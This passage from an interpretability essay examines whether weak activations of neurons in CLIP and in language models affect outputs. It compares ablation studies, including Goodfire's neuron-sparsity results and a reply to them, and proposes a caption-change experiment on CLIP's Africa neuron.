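In a harder test, they replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A perfect description would score 1, and using the neuron's average activation for every image would score 0. The best earlier method scored 0.02 and the weighted sums scored 0.07. Including the weaker activations improves the descriptions, but they still miss most of what these neurons contribute.

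The impact measurements cover only the ResNet-50. The correlation tests also covered a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 (a set of small images), and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and the methods ranked in a similar order. CLIP and SigLIP were only used as tools, so none of these results are about CLIP neurons.

### What is known about CLIP itself

Goh and colleagues made one direct test. To check their account of how CLIP represents emotions, they ran the model on a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the main neuron for an emotion, and found that the image matched the corresponding word better. This shows that the neurons they tested can affect the output. But they didn't report how the effect varied with the size of the increase, and a blank image has no competing content.

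The architecture suggests that weak positive activations have at least some effect. In Bu and Gandelsman's breakdown of CLIP's output, each neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by an attention weight and a fixed vector. With the same attention weights, an activation of 5 contributes half as much as one of 10, and there is no threshold below which a positive activation contributes nothing. This gives some support to weighting images by activation, as in the curve-neuron study.

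Bu and Gandelsman replaced 80% of the routes from neurons to the output with their averages and lost only about 5% of ImageNet accuracy. However, they replaced the same routes for every image, whatever the neurons' activations, so the result is evidence about which routes matter, not which activation levels do.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, addressed this question more directly, using vision-transformer versions of CLIP. They measured the part of each neuron's contribution that reaches the output through later attention layers. Accuracy barely changed when they kept this contribution only for the images on which it was largest and replaced it with its average for the rest. When they instead replaced it for the 100 images with the largest contributions, accuracy dropped significantly. They concluded that each neuron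 has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

That seems to contradict the ResNet-50 results, in which the top 2% of images supplied only about 14% of the impact. Part of the difference arises because Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the size of the neuron's contribution, which puts the largest contributions at the top by definition, while Oikarinen and Weng ranked them by activation. The rest arises because Gandelsman and colleagues changed all the neurons in a layer at once. If 100 neurons each shift an image's score by 0.01 in random directions, the sizes of the shifts add up to 1, but the score typically changes by only about 0.1 because most of the shifts cancel out. Small effects can therefore make up most of a neuron's total impact and still matter little when many neurons act together.

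### The case for concentrating on strong activations

Cammarata, who made the CLIP plots, now puts more emphasis on the top of the range. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately.

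According to a note to this estimate, the share depends heavily on how far into the weak activations one counts. One example is the Trump neuron, which activates weakly for "Make America Great Again" hats and people related to him. Cammarata says that including weaker activations tends to add related things and doesn't usually make a neuron incomprehensible.

The definition of a strong activation also matters. The top few percent of images can include many that activate a neuron only weakly, so the same neuron could have several functions if strong activations are defined by percentile, but only one if they are defined by activation level. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more commonly used and is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons.

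The Africa neuron is a harder case for this view than the Trump neuron. Anyone worried about bias needs to know that the neuron responds to ethnicity, even if its responses to flags and people's appearance could both be described as responses to a region.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of weak activations directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token in each layer, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

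A reply posted in November 2026 tested how far this generalises. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in all four families of ordinary (non-expert) models:

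| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share indicates how much of a model's activity we can ignore, and the number indicates how many neurons we would have to understand to explain a single prediction. Both sets of results can be right, but one gives more reason than the other for optimism about explaining the model.

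The reply also points out that Goodfire left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. That is still a small share, but the Gemma figures suggest that many models depend on considerably more of their weaker activations than the model Goodfire chose.

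### Why language models don't answer the question for CLIP

The Goodfire test compares different neurons on the same token, whereas a CLIP plot compares different images for the same neuron. If a neuron never exceeds 3 and 320 others exceed 3 on some token, the test would discard that neuron on that token even at its maximum. The "weakest 92.2%" is therefore not the same as the weak part of each neuron's range.

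The ReLU in RN50-x4 sets negative values to zero, so they can't affect what the model does, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passes negative activations on in full. In Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which is close to zero or positive, and a second number, which can have either sign. If the gate is 2.9 and the second number is −2, the activation is −5.8. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that has its effect only through negative activations. It promotes the name "John" in unrelated contexts, including text about the Gospel of John and text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

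Later layers in a deep model can also compensate for a missing neuron. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the neurons in one layer of CLIP's vision transformer with their averages, accuracy was 52.3%. When they removed only the contributions passing through later attention layers, without letting the rest of the model change in response, accuracy was 29.6%. In RN50-x4, only attention pooling comes after the neurons in the plots, so the model has little left to compensate with, and weak activations there could matter more.

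Finally, language models and CLIP do different tasks. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a CLIP user may care about a single choice between two captions. If the captions have similar scores, a small change can reverse that choice.

### An experiment on CLIP that would answer it

Anyone with the model's weights could run the following test on the Africa neuron from the plot:

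1. Run a large image collection through the model and put every image in its activation bin, as for the labelled plot.
2. Compare each image with a fixed list of captions, such as "a photo taken in Ghana" and "a photo taken in London", and record the best match.
3. Set the neuron's output to zero at every grid position, rerun attention pooling, and record the best match again.
4. For each bin, calculate the average change in each caption's score and the share of images whose best caption changes.
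5. Multiply that share by the number of images in the bin.

The last two steps matter because the largest change in score needn't produce the most changes of caption. In this invented example, removing the neuron lowers the Ghana score in proportion to the activation and leaves the London score alone:

| Picture | Activation | Ghana score | London score | Does the best caption change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
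| Ghanaian flag | 30 | 0.310 → 0.280 | 0.190 | No |
| Woman on a London street | 10 | 0.236 → 0.226 | 0.231 | Yes |

If the best caption changed for 10% of the 50 images in a strong bin and 2% of the 1,000 images in a middle bin, the middle bin would account for 20 of the 25 changes.

The replacement value needs some care because different values test different things. Setting the activation to zero shows what happens if the neuron never fires, while setting it to the neuron's average removes only what distinguishes one image from another. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared these and other replacements, including values taken from other inputs, in language models and vision transformers. It would be sensible to report results for at least two replacements. Repeating the test on randomly chosen neurons with similar activations would show how often captions change when any active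 neuron is removed.

The model's other two Africa neurons may supply much of the same information. Removing the three neurons one at a time, in pairs, and all together would show whether they compensate for one another.

Step 3 can't measure inhibition, because a neuron whose activation is negative at every grid position in an image already has an output of zero. To test for inhibition, one could paste a rainbow flag into photographs of Trump and see whether the Trump neuron's activation falls and the captions change. Pasting a plain striped flag of the same size in the same place would control for the effect of covering that part of the photograph.

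The most informative images for testing the Africa neuron would be pictures of people, taken outside Africa, that activate it moderately. If removing the neuron makes CLIP less likely to match these images with African countries, the neuron's response to ethnicity affects which countries CLIP associates with people. If the captions CLIP matches to the images change only when all three Africa neurons are removed, that response may still have an effect, but removing any one neuron would not have revealed it.
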